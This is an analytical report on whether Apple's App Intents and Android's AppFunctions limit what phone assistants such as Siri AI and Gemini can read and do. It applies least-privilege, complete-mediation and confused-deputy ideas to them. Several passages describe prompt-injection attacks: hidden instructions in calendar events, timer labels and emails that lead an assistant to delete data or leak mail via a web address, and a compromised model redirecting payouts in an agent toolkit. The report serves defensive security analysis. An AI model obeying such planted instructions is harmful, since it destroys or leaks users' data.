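# Do App Intents and AppFunctions Limit What Phone Assistants Can Do?

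## What least privilege means for a phone assistant

App Intents on Apple devices and AppFunctions on Android are operating system features that let an app list operations an AI assistant may run for the user. A to-do app might list "create a task", with a title and a due time as inputs. The user makes the request in ordinary words, and Siri or Gemini fills in the inputs and runs the operation without anyone opening the app. Because the two systems do much the same job, this report calls both intent frameworks, and it calls the operations that apps list there declared actions. Apple and Google present this as a controlled way to let assistants act, because developers decide which operations to list.

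Suppose a clinic's app declares two actions, one that books an appointment and one that cancels it. The phone's assistant can also read the screen, draft emails and look things up on the web. If the user opens a test result in the app, the assistant can read it, even though neither declared action returns test results. Siri AI, the new version of Siri that Apple (2026) announced in June, can answer questions about what is on the user's screen. The developer has limited the assistant to two operations through the framework, but whether this limits the assistant more broadly depends on what else it can do on the phone.

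### How phones keep apps apart

Every third-party app on an iPhone runs in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' files or changing the device. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, the system gives each app its own home directory, and an app can access anything outside it only through services that the system explicitly provides. An app's entitlements, which are signed labels it cannot alter, control its access to user information and to features such as iCloud.

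Android separates apps much as older Unix systems separate user accounts. According to Google's *Application Sandbox*, the system gives every app its own user ID and process, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces the separation between apps. If app A tries to read app B's data, or to dial the phone without permission, the attempt fails, whatever the developer intended. On a properly configured device, an app generally has to compromise the kernel to escape its sandbox.

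User permissions let apps past these barriers. On an iPhone, an app needs the user's consent to access calendars, contacts, photos, the microphone, the camera and many other things, and Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* notes that the user can withdraw consent later in Settings. Google's *Permissions on Android* distinguishes install-time permissions, which Android grants automatically when the user installs an app, from runtime permissions, which the app has to request while it runs. Google applies the runtime rules to preinstalled apps as well. However, being preinstalled is one way an app can get onto the allowlist for the most restricted permissions, such as access to text messages and call logs.

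A permission of this kind usually covers a whole class of data and lasts until the user revokes it. The app holds it regardless of what the app is doing. This works fairly well because most apps need little beyond their own data.

An assistant needs much more access than an ordinary app. It is an AI system, built into a phone or installed on it, that reads data and acts in apps for the user, so its usefulness depends roughly on how much it can do across apps. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a demonstration at Apple's June keynote in which a single request involved the open web, private messages and a channel for sending information out. A presenter asked Siri to plan a watch party for a World Cup match. Siri got the schedule from the internet, suggested dishes from the two countries playing, found a mention of coconut cookies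 in the user's message history, drafted an invitation and prepared it to send to a group chat.

Most of Apple's privacy work here protects users against Apple and eavesdroppers, and does little to prevent misuse by the assistant itself. Apple states that its cloud servers do not store the personal data in a request or make it accessible to Apple or anyone else, and that the index of the user's content and the toolbox of app actions work entirely on the device. But as Scientific American points out, encryption cannot stop an assistant from misusing access it already has.

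### From fixed commands to models that choose

Phone assistants used to have less reach. Apple (2016) first opened Siri to other companies' apps with SiriKit, part of iOS 10, but only for messaging, phone calls, photo search, ride booking, personal payments, workouts and some controls in cars. Apple's *Hey Siri, book me a ride* (2016) featured Lyft and Uber bookings and Skype calls. Apple defined the types of request, and apps could support only those. App Intents, which Apple introduced in 2022, let developers define their own actions. Google's Android counterpart requires Android 16 or later, according to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*. Apple gives September 14, 2026 as the release date of Siri AI. Holt (2026), in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*, reported that it arrived that day with iOS 27, though matters were still unsettled for users in the EU and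 China. Siri AI is much more ambitious than the old Siri, which Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reported using for little beyond reminders, timers, music and, in the car, messages.

The most important change for security in this history is that a model now picks the action. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a conference talk for developers, says that the model decides which declared action to call and with what inputs. Google describes the same arrangement on Android, where the agent selects a function and its parameters based on the user's prompt. A misheard SiriKit request could go wrong in only a handful of ways, but a model chooses from all the actions that apps have made available to it. Its choice depends on all the text it is given, including text that the user did not write.

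### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This mainly limits damage, because a program that goes wrong can misuse only the authority it holds. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit afterwards.

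In the paper's first example, an airline's reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print a flight's passenger list. The airline might not let the reservation agent print the list, so that police requests for it go to the right level of management. The clinic's app is nearly the same, with two operations granted and one kind of reading withheld. But the airline's rule would achieve very little if the reservation agent could read the printout over the boarding agent's shoulder.

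The principle of complete mediation addresses this gap. Saltzer and Schroeder state it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They picture a wall around each thing that needs protection, with a door and a guard who demands a match between something the guard knows and something the visitor possesses. The protection fails if there is a way around the door. The principle also requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. An operating system can establish that Siri or Gemini is the caller, meaning the program that asks it to run a declared action, but it is much harder to establish whether the call traces back to the user's wishes or to a sentence in a stranger's email.

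Saltzer and Schroeder called their principles warnings rather than absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of potential trouble, and the designer should either account for that trouble or show that it is unimportant.

Applying least privilege to an assistant takes some care over what "the job" is. If the job is everything a user might ever ask, the smallest sufficient set of privileges is close to the whole phone, and the principle constrains nothing. The sensible unit is the single task. For a task $t$, let $H(t)$ be everything the assistant is able to read and do while it works on $t$, and let $N(t)$ be the part that $t$ requires. The excess is

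$$E(t) = H(t) \setminus N(t),$$

that is, whatever the assistant could do and has no need to do. An attacker who gains influence over the model can use anything in $E(t)$, and an ordinary mistake can land anywhere inside it.

In one of Google's own examples, the user asks the assistant to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The task requires access to one message and one list, but the sample function that searches mail accepts any search string, so the assistant can query the entire mailbox while the task runs. This excess access comes from the declared action itself, not from screen reading. Any fixed list of actions will allow some excess, because developers write the list before they know what users will ask for.

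$N(t)$ is also hard to determine in advance. The assistant cannot tell which message holds the recipe until it has searched, and a request to plan a party may not make clear whether to send the invitations. The operations in $E(t)$ also differ in the harm they can do. Apple's talk describes an imaginary app for tea lovers, in which ordering tea can cost the user money, posting to a public feed can leak data, and deleting a photo can destroy it. Setting a brewing timer looks harmless, but a timer can carry a text label, and an attacker who controls the label can plant instructions that the model reads later, when the user asks for a list of timers. The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying which authority to worry about, and the number of operations in $E(t)$ should not be treated as a risk score.

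### When a list of actions is a boundary

Excess measures how tight a limit is, but first we need to know whether the assistant is limited at all. A list of declared actions is a real boundary only if it covers every route by which the assistant can reach the app, covers reading as well as acting, and still holds after an attacker has deceived the model. A list could meet all three conditions and allow far too much, for example by including a mail search that accepts any query. But if it fails any of them, tightening the list leaves a way around it.

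The condition about routes is complete mediation applied to a phone. An assistant may reach the clinic's app through the actions the app declares. It may also read the screen or search the personal index, which stores the phone's messages, mail, photos and app content. On some Android phones it can also use screen control, tapping and typing in the app as a person would. A check on one of these paths may be well worthwhile, particularly if that path allows the most harmful operations, but it is little evidence that the others are checked.

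Reading needs its own condition because it is easily mistaken for a harmless step before acting. Saltzer and Schroeder separated permission to read from permission to write, and called it "confinement" when a borrowed program could use data but not release it. Their example was a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. An assistant with free access to private data is in the same position, and one outgoing channel is enough for a leak. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Scientific American judged that Siri's new abilities bring all three together in a phone assistant. Apple cites Willison's formula in its talk and widens the last element to any action that has side effects.

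The condition about deception exists because of indirect prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and any material the assistant has fetched as one stream of text, and nothing in it reliably marks which parts are instructions to follow. A stranger can therefore hide instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a web page, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. In Apple's example, the user asks for help with a tea party, and the assistant reads a calendar event that contains an instruction to delete sensitive data. Apple's talk distinguishes attacks that change which action runs from attacks that change only the inputs, as when a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. Apple calls the problem an active research area. Attacks of this kind have worked on shipped products. In 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security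 found that a single email could plant instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and make it leak data when the recipient later asked about something unrelated. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known use of it.

The sandbox still holds in such cases because it is a deterministic check. Ordinary code enforces the rule and gives the same result whatever text the model has read. A prompt-level safeguard is probabilistic because it depends on a model's judgement. For example, Apple recommends wrapping untrusted text in tags that mark it as such, but acknowledges in the talk that an attacker can write an injection that negates the tags. Apple advises developers to start with deterministic measures, whose guarantees are easier to audit, and add probabilistic ones on top.

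People who accept all of this still disagree about what intent frameworks achieve. Some see declared actions as a real boundary, because the operating system runs only the actions a developer has listed and can require confirmation or an unlocked phone first. Others say these actions limit the app but not the assistant, which can still read and act in other ways however short the list is. Still others rely mostly on safeguards in the prompt and the model, arguing that an assistant able to run open-ended errands will always hold more authority than any one errand needs. They disagree largely about facts: whether an assistant can act in an app that declares nothing, how much it can read without calling a declared action, how easily outside content can steer the actions that apps do declare, and whether any of the checks would hold if the assistant were untrustworthy.

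## The case that declared actions are a real boundary

When Siri or Gemini runs a declared action, the model only produces a request that names the action and fills in its inputs. Ordinary code in the operating system decides whether to allow the request, and if it does, the app's own code does the work. Apple and Google base their case on this arrangement. A hidden instruction in an email may cause the model to request something harmful, but the model can request only actions that a developer has declared, and the operating system can still refuse. In *The Intelligent OS*, a post for Android developers, McCullough (2026) says that AppFunctions provides "a structured framework and more control".

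How much control the boundary provides depends on the individual checks. Apple's checks mostly concern what an action does, while Google's mostly concern who is asking for it.

### How Siri gets to run an action

On Apple devices, a declared action is a small unit of code called an intent, with named inputs and a method that performs the action. Siri's model can use an intent only if the developer also adopts an app schema, Apple's standard description of a common action such as deleting photos or creating a timer. In Apple's tea-app example, the intent that deletes a photo adopts a schema called deleteAssets, and the action then joins the toolbox from which Siri's model picks.

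This step narrows the available actions more than one might expect, given that developers can define their own. Apple writes the schemas, much as it wrote SiriKit's list of request types, so the model still chooses among kinds of action that Apple anticipated. A developer with an unusual feature can write a custom intent for it and offer it through other parts of the system, such as the Shortcuts app, where users build automations.

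Suppose the user asks Siri to delete a photo. The model picks the intent and decides which photo to pass to it. If the request is ambiguous, Siri can first ask the user to clarify. In a second developer talk, Apple gives the example of someone who wants to message a contact but has several with similar names. Once the inputs are complete, and before the intent runs, iOS evaluates the risk using fixed data about the action and the current state of the system. If the risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm. iOS then runs the intent only if the user agrees, so the app has nothing to undo if they decline.

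The fixed data describes side effects. Apple treats deletion as high-risk, and it also singles out actions that could send data off the phone or change content the user shares with other people. This data comes with the schema at no extra effort, which is an advantage because developers vary a lot in how much thought they give to security. Any photo app that adopts deleteAssets gets Apple's assessment of what deleting photos can do, even if its developer never considered that a stranger's text might trigger the deletion.

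The evaluation must also consider the current state, because some actions are dangerous only in certain circumstances, so the same action may run silently in one situation and require confirmation in another. Apple does not fully exempt even timers from confirmation, because they have a text label. Apple says little about which facts the evaluation considers or how it weighs them. An outside reviewer can therefore establish that the confirmation step exists and that a refusal blocks the action, but not exactly when the user will be asked to confirm.

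Whether Siri asks for confirmation before changing shared content also depends on the developer. Siri may change a personal calendar event without asking, but ask first if the event is a lunch with other people. By default, it assumes that an app's content is private to the user, so the app has to report when an item is shared or public and keep that status current. If a calendar app's developer leaves this out, Siri could move a lunch with ten guests without asking.

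The app also affects what the user sees when confirming an action, because Siri can show the title, subtitle and image that the app supplies for the item. If two events are both titled "Lunch", the user may well approve a change to the wrong one.

Apple says only that actions with risky side effects are "more likely" to bring up a confirmation. A developer who wants to guarantee one can request it in the intent's own method, so that it appears on every call regardless of the risk evaluation's result. A banking app, for example, could ask before each transfer.

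Apple offers a similar guarantee to developers who build an assistant into their own app with its Foundation Models framework. The developer writes code that runs before every tool call. In the tea app, this code asks the user before ordering tea and raises an error if the user refuses, which stops the order. It lets other tools run without asking. Because every call goes through the same check, the developer doesn't have to remember to add it to each tool. This is very close to the guard at the door that Saltzer and Schroeder described, although it protects only that one assistant's tools.

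### Why developers can tighten the unlocking rule but not loosen it

Siri answers from the lock screen, which is useful when the user's hands are full. But someone who picks up a locked phone can try to run actions by talking to it. Apple's main defence is to require the phone to be unlocked for risky actions.

The developer sets the unlocking rule for a custom intent. For an intent that adopts a schema, Apple supplies a default based on how sensitive the action and its data are, and the developer can make that default stricter but not looser. For example, if deleteAssets requires an unlocked phone and the developer tries to allow deletion from the lock screen, the app will fail to build, and the error message will show the weakest rule that Apple permits.

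Apple doesn't explain at length why developers can tighten the rule but not loosen it, though the reasons are fairly easy to infer. A developer who loosened it would make the app more convenient, but the phone's owner would bear the loss if a thief took advantage. Tightening it only makes the app less convenient. The minimum also has to apply to every app that adopts the schema, because someone holding a stolen phone can try them all and use the most permissive one. A common minimum lets the owner rely on the rule without checking each app.

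A build error is about as firm as a check can be, because it takes effect before the app reaches any phone and doesn't depend on a model. But it covers only a narrow threat. An unlocked phone in its owner's hand satisfies even the strictest rule, so the rule doesn't stop an instruction hidden in a message that the owner asks Siri to summarise. Protection against that kind of attack has to come from the risk evaluation and the confirmation.

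### How a call travels on Android

On Android, a declared action starts as an ordinary function in the app's code, which the developer marks with an annotation. The clinic's booking action from the previous section might look like this in Kotlin, a common language for Android apps:

```kotlin
/** Books an appointment with a clinician. */
@AppFunction(isDescribedByKDoc = true)
suspend fun bookAppointment(
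    context: AppFunctionContext,
    clinicianId: Int,
    start: LocalDateTime
): Appointment
```

The comment on the first line becomes the description given to the model. The assistant must supply a whole number that identifies the clinician, plus a date and time, and it gets back the new appointment. Google's Jetpack library generates an XML file, a structured text file that lists every such function in an app with its inputs and output. Android uses the file to index the functions available on the phone. Google compares the result to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, though those tools usually run on servers and these functions run on the phone.

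When the user asks for an appointment, the assistant searches the index, checks that the function is switched on, and sends Android a request with the inputs. Android wakes the clinic's app, which runs its own code and returns a result or an error. The assistant gets no access to the app's files, except that the app can grant access to a file included in its response, such as a photo.

Google's technical reference for the framework, *android.app.appfunctions*, requires every function to appear in the XML file. If an assistant asks for one that doesn't exist, Android itself returns an error. Functions that an app registers while it is running, introduced in Android 17, also need an entry in the file. The app can tie such a function to a single screen. Google's example returns the text of the open note, and the app withdraws the function when the user leaves that screen. This gives the assistant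 much less excess authority than a function that searches all notes at any time, because the access lasts only while the note is on display.

Android also protects the app's side of the connection. An Android app receives these calls through a service, a component that other programs can connect to, and the developer has to declare that connecting to it requires a permission named BIND_APP_FUNCTION_SERVICE. Fahrezi's *Add AppFunctions related permissions*, a change to Android's source code, created this permission so that only the system can make the connection. Another app therefore can't connect directly to the clinic's service to run the booking function. For calls to declared actions, this comes close to complete mediation, since every call has to go through the operating system.

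### Who may call

The rules on which programs may call other apps' functions have changed several times. Fahrezi's original design had two permissions for this. EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS went to preinstalled apps in Android's assistant role. EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_TRUSTED went to system packages in a role called System UI Intelligence, which had to meet Android's privacy requirements for capturing content. Apps could refuse callers that had only the first permission, but not callers that had the second. Android Authority's *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024) reported that the Google app held the assistant role and a component named Android System Intelligence held the other. Under this plan, a developer could have refused calls from Gemini while accepting them from the system component.

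The right to refuse callers did not last. Adesina's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission* extended the ordinary permission from the assistant role to any privileged system app, but kept the option to refuse. By the next change, MingWei's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*, the sentence about refusing callers had disappeared from the permission's description. MingWei's change made it a "normal" (install-time) permission and added two new conditions: the caller must be on an allowlist kept on the device, and the user can approve or disapprove its access.

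Advani withdrew this version in *Revert "Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS per..."* after an automated monitor linked it to a bug. A later change in the copy of Android's source code hosted by the e Foundation, developer of the Android variant /e/OS, rewrites the permission again. In its public list of permissions, Google now gives the protection level as normal and says that Android enforces the allowlist when an app tries to use the framework.

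The allowlist now provides most of the protection that the permission used to provide. Without it, the move to "normal" would look like a serious loosening, since the same level covers ordinary internet access. In the e Foundation's copy of the code, the allowlist's entries are signed packages, so an app that only borrows the name of a listed assistant should not pass. MingWei (2025), in *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*, applied the same logic to the index, so an app that has the permission but isn't a valid agent cannot look up the functions that other apps offer.

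Developers have less say than under the first design. From Android 17, an app no longer learns which program called it, because the field for the caller's name is always empty. Google also strongly recommends that apps treat all callers the same way. The clinic can switch a function off for everyone, but it has no obvious way to serve one assistant and refuse another. The user and whoever maintains the allowlist now make that choice.

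Users' control over callers' access is recent and still incomplete. Google's *AppFunctionManager* reference page describes a property that apps can set to declare that they support user control. For apps that set it, Android no longer gives callers "always allow" access at installation. For all other apps, callers still get that access by default, though the user can restrict or block it in the system settings. Google's *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026), a list of additions generated on August 28, includes the new property.

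Three days later, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) described a new "Agents" page in the privacy settings of a test version of Android. The page is meant to list the agents that can access information or take actions within apps, but it was still empty when the reporters looked. That update, the second quarterly release of Android 17, had a stable release by November 12, according to Siddiqui's *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (2026).

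Google says that a future release will ignore the new property, which presumably means that every app will move to user control. Until then, an existing app whose developer has changed nothing is open to every caller on the allowlist unless the user closes it, and many users will not know that it is open.

### How far Gemini's access has opened

Google has built much of the Android system for declared actions, but few developers can use it with Gemini so far. In February 2026, McCullough reported that Gemini on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones could use AppFunctions to find pictures in the Samsung Gallery app and show them without the user leaving Gemini. Gemini could also handle calendars, notes and tasks on phones from several manufacturers.

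Other developers had to wait, since the connection with Gemini was in a private preview with trusted testers as of May 2026. According to Google's overview of AppFunctions, only a limited number of apps and system agents can use the whole pipeline. The preview was still private when Google announced Android 17 in *Android 17 is Here*. Android 17 did let apps register functions at runtime, and it let assistants search for functions and follow changes in their state. Google also released a "skill" for coding assistants that finds suitable features in an app and writes the AppFunctions for them. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* describes another use for companies, in which authorized assistants use the framework to supply on-device agents with data about the device itself.

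*AppFunctions EAP interest*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives an example of the wait. The developer makes a record-keeping app for cattle farmers, who often can't touch a screen while they work. The app used to take voice commands through Google Assistant but lost that connection in the move to Gemini. The developer had since written an AppFunction that records cattle events, and had applied for early access on July 30, 2026. In the post, the developer asks whether there is anything else to do and when functions defined by apps will become callable.

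On October 28, Google announced another way for developers to reach Gemini, the Connected Apps Platform. *Google adding more Connected Apps to Gemini and Search* (Li, 2026) describes it as a unified route into both Gemini and Google Search. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports that it began as a preview for developers in the United States, when Gemini and Search already had more than 50 connected apps. An integration that also works in Search can't depend entirely on a function inside an Android phone. The platform therefore at best partly answers the cattle developer, who wanted to know when Gemini would call a function on the phone.

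Opening access slowly is sensible security practice, but it means that Android's checks have not been tested much by hostile apps or by many competing assistants, which is when an allowlist and per-caller settings would matter most. Apple's checks have been used more widely, but only since Siri AI came out.

### What the checks secure

The strongest part of the makers' case is that a list of typed actions puts a limit on what a deceived model can do. Let $A$ be the list of actions that apps have declared, and for each action $a$ let $X_a$ be the set of inputs that its types allow. Every call that the model can make through the framework then belongs to

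$$C = \{(a, x) : a \in A,\ x \in X_a\}.$$

An attacker who fully controls the model's choices can make any call in $C$, including several in a row, but no text the model reads can add a new call to $C$. A prompt-level safeguard cannot guarantee this limit.

For the clinic, $C$ contains bookings and cancellations. At worst, an attacker could cancel every appointment and make many unwanted ones, which could harm a patient who has waited months for treatment. However, the attacker can't use these two actions to fetch test results. The developer can work out these limits in advance without knowing anything about the model.

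A function's inputs and their types partly limit what an attacker can do with it. Google's sample function for adding a calendar event accepts a title and a start time but no guests, so an attacker can't use it to leak information by inviting an outsider. The title is free text, though, so the attacker can write any text into the user's calendar. Dates and ID numbers give an attacker much less freedom than text does, but most useful actions need some text.

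The boundary also depends on which actions a developer declares, and a developer can easily misjudge what a list allows. Google's sample notes app lets an assistant list, create and edit notes. It has no delete function, but the edit function accepts new content for any note, so an assistant could presumably destroy a note by replacing its text with a blank. Developers have to judge each function by the worst thing its inputs permit, because its name is a poor guide to that.

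These limits are also easier to inspect than a model's behaviour. The XML file on Android lists everything an app offers, and a developer can print the functions registered on a connected phone with a single command. On Apple devices, a developer can check whether an unlocking rule is too weak by trying to build the app. Measuring how often a model follows hidden instructions requires attacking it many times, and the result may change with the next version. This difference is why Apple prefers to start with deterministic measures. Apple's own risk evaluation is the hardest part to inspect, because an outsider can only try actions in different situations and note when Siri asks for confirmation.

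The makers can also argue that declared actions give assistants less reason to operate apps through the screen. Well before Android 16 came out, Android Authority noted that Gemini could in theory operate any app by combining screen reading with simulated touch input, but expected poor results because the model would lack context. That approach has no inputs with defined types and no list of functions to inspect, and the assistant can use everything a user can tap. If developers declare the common actions, an assistant needs this approach less often. Declared actions therefore offer some protection even on a phone that allows other ways to operate apps, as long as the assistant uses them when they are available. McCullough presents Google's own screen control as a way to cover interactions that have no dedicated integration yet.

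## The case that declared actions limit the app and not the assistant

The limit in the makers' case is firm, because no text that a model reads can add a call to the set $C$. But $C$ takes in every app on the phone, and no single developer controls its size. The critics' argument starts there and has four steps:

1. A developer's list fixes what one app offers.
2. The assistant holds the lists of all the installed apps at once, plus whatever it can read or do without them.
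3. It holds all of this during every task, however small the task is.
4. So every developer can be careful and the assistant can still have far more authority than the task needs.

In the notation used earlier for what an assistant can read and do, this comes to roughly

$$H(t) = A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n \cup R \cup U,$$

where $A_i$ is the list that app $i$ declares, $R$ is what the assistant can read through the screen and the personal index, and $U$ is what it can do through screen control. The task $t$ appears nowhere on the right-hand side. The developer of app $i$ controls one term out of many.

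NowSecure, which sells security testing for mobile apps, similarly says that on iOS 27 an app still controls which actions it exposes but no longer controls when Siri selects them as part of a longer errand. The clinic in the earlier example can let an assistant cancel appointments, and it can ask the user to confirm each time, but it can't control what the assistant read just before requesting the cancellation.

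### The confused deputy

Security engineers have had a name for this problem since 1988, when Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy*. The case dated from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics about how people used the language, so the engineers gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it write over the billing records.

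Nobody broke into anything, and the compiler's code was correct when it was written. According to Hardy, it became wrong when the engineers added the extra permission. The compiler then acted with authority from both the customer and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had legitimate reasons to write there.

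An assistant is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, but with much broader permissions. When Gemini calls a mail app's search function, Android can check that Gemini is an approved caller, but the basic form of the call doesn't show whether the search began with the user's request or with a sentence on a web page. The problem is worse for an assistant because its model can mistake a stranger's instructions for the user's, whereas Hardy's compiler did exactly what its code told it to do.

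The same gap exists in the software that developers use to build AI agents. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three such toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. By default, all three let a developer choose which tools the model can use, but none checks whether a particular call, with its inputs, is authorised. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, a compromised model requested a call that would redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it. The account number had the right form, which is all a type check can establish.

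Those toolkits run in companies' own software, so the audit is not direct evidence about phones. On phones too, though, a typed list determines only which calls are possible, not whether the user wanted a particular call. Apple goes further than the audited toolkits by having iOS evaluate the risk of each call before it runs. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) documents an attack of this type outside mock systems, between apps on ChatGPT's live app platform.

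### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Hardy's compiler destroyed data, and an assistant can also leak it. A leak requires the three conditions Willison (2025) set out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: the assistant has access to private data, it reads untrusted content that an outsider can use to steer the model, and it has an outgoing channel that can carry the data to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, so the trifecta is useful for designing assistants as well as for warning about their risks.

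Willison worries most about people combining tools. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the attacks on his list, usually by closing the channel that let data out. That works when one company controls the whole product. But someone who connects a model to tools from several sources can bring all three ingredients together even if each tool is harmless on its own, and no tool's maker can prevent it. Outgoing channels are also easy to overlook, since any web request can carry stolen text, even one that only loads an image.

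The post was about the Model Context Protocol. Google compares AppFunctions to that protocol, and on a phone every app a user installs is another source of tools. The comparison is a little unfair to the phone makers, because Apple and Google control the layer all the calls go through and could in principle watch for dangerous combinations, which an individual app developer can't do.

In its 2026 security talk, Apple describes an attack that combines two actions. The user asks for a summary of an email, and an attacker steers the model into opening a web page whose address has the email's text appended to it. Returning a message and opening a page are both ordinary functions for an app to offer. The leak comes from running one after the other, so neither developer would find it by reviewing their own app's functions.

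Willison had applied this reasoning to Siri more than a year before that talk. In March 2025, Apple announced that the more personal Siri it had promised would take longer than it had thought. Apple's statement gave no reason for the delay. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Willison wrote that he had a hunch security was part of the reason, because the new Siri would read information in apps and then act on it. He called this "the worst possible combination for prompt injection attacks".

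Apple's later talk doesn't confirm it either, but it does show that Apple and its critics now analyse the danger in the same way. Apple cites the trifecta by name and says it used some of the recommended safeguards in designing Siri AI. They still disagree about scale. Apple asks each developer to list the untrusted sources that feed the app's own AI feature and the side effects of the app's actions. For the talk's imaginary tea app, the untrusted sources are a feed of friends' posts and the user's calendar, since anyone can send an invitation. A developer can do this for one app in an afternoon. For Siri, the list would have to cover the sources and side effects of every app on the phone, in every order, and only Apple is in a position to attempt it.

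### One recipe and 200 functions

An assistant can do more than the functions that apps declare, as in Google's example of the noodle recipe in Lisa's email. A mail app's search function returns matching messages, the assistant picks out the ingredients, and a shopping app's function adds them to the list.

If the phone had 40 apps and each declared five functions, the assistant would have 200 functions. The task needs two, so 198, or 99%, would be excess. The app and function counts are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and Android is still far from reaching them.

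Careful developers can do little to lower that percentage. If all 40 cut their lists from five functions to three, the assistant would hold 120 functions and the excess would still be 98%. An assistant might show its model only a few functions at a time, which probably helps the model choose well. This does not reduce the assistant's authority, because the assistant selects those functions itself and can search the phone's index again partway through a task.

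Counting single functions also understates the problem, because a leak takes at least two steps. Suppose each of the 40 apps has one function that returns private data and one that can send something out. Each developer can review the pair in their own app, which covers 40 pairs in total. The assistant can combine any reading function with any sending function, which makes 1,600 pairs, 1,560 of them between two different apps. Doubling the number of apps would double the pairs that developers can review and quadruple the total.

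The recipe task also favours the critics in another way. Its mail search supplies two parts of the trifecta, because a mailbox is private and anyone can write to it. A stranger could send a message containing the words "Lisa noodle recipe", and it might well turn up in the results. The shopping function takes text, but the text stays in the user's list unless the user shares that list. An attacker would therefore need one of the other 198 functions for a good way to send data out. If the assistant had only the two functions it needed, a hidden instruction could do little more than tamper with the shopping list.

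Researchers have begun to measure authority against the task in this way. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of "skills" (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent), judges whether a skill is over-privileged relative to a particular request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent needs least privilege at five levels. For the recipe, they would be:

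- **Inventory:** which of the 200 functions the assistant can see.
- **Invocation:** whether the current step needs the function. Once the assistant has found the recipe, it has no reason to search the mail again.
- **Argument:** whether the inputs fit the task. "Lisa noodle recipe" does and "password reset" does not, though both are valid text.
- **Data:** how much comes back. Google's sample function returns a list of message summaries, when the task needs one set of ingredients.
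- **Delegation:** what a helper program receives. If the assistant hands the shopping step to another agent, that agent should not get access to the mail as well.

An intent framework deals mainly with the inventory, one app at a time. Input types help a little with arguments by ruling out values of the wrong form.

### What the other routes add

An assistant that can read the screen as well as call declared functions can see whatever an app is displaying, even if the app declares nothing. If the user has a bank statement open while asking about noodles, the assistant may be able to read the statement. Screen reading is limited to what is on display and gives the assistant no new way to act, but it can bring in untrusted content, such as a stranger's web page.

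The personal index lets the assistant read much more. The assistant may be able to find Lisa's recipe there without calling the mail app's function, and then the mail developer's choices about what to return make no difference. The errand would need one declared function instead of two, and the count of unneeded functions would rise from 198 to 199, even though the assistant could now read messages, photos and files rather than just one mailbox. A count of declared functions therefore barely reflects the largest increase in what the assistant can read. In Siri AI, according to Scientific American, a component that Apple calls the system orchestrator coordinates the index, the information on the screen and the tools that act inside apps.

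Screen control also lets the assistant act. On Android phones that support it, Google's *Android Computer Control* framework lets a preinstalled assistant open and operate other apps, which don't need any special code. Suppose ten of the 40 apps can be controlled this way. In those ten, the five declared functions no longer limit what the assistant can do. If one of them were a notes app that declared no delete function but had a delete button, the assistant could press the button. It no longer makes sense to count the extra actions, because nobody has listed everything a person can do by tapping through an app.

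Google does limit this route, but not through the actions that developers declare. Android asks the user for permission the first time the assistant tries to operate a given app, and Siddiqui found that Google's list of permitted apps had 114 entries in November 2026. Gemini also stops before checkout so that the user can confirm the purchase.

### The platforms' best reply

Apple and Google can answer that phones have always granted authority per app, and that this has served people fairly well. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes phone permissions as an application of least privilege and recommends a similar model for agents. On this view, an assistant is another app with broad permissions, which users can withdraw if they dislike them. The newest version of Android lets users do this separately for each assistant and each app.

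Broad grants were tolerable for apps because an app does what its developer programmed it to do, which makes them a weaker precedent for assistants. A mail app displays text from strangers, but no sentence in a message can make it search the mailbox and open a web page. An assistant's actions depend on what it reads, so a permanent grant covers behaviour that nobody wrote or reviewed. Separate grants also don't account for combinations. A user who gives the assistant access to both the mail app and the browser has, perhaps without realising it, also let it carry information from one to the other.

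Google has taken a step from per-app towards per-task permission. In version 37.2 of Android's programming interface, an assistant can open a session for one user request, name the apps it expects to use, and keep the user's consent until the session closes. Google's *AppInteractionSession* page gives convenience as the reason, since an assistant that needs the same app twice in one task doesn't have to ask twice. *Android 17 QPR2 is here* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Google released an Android update in November, which probably matches version 37.2.

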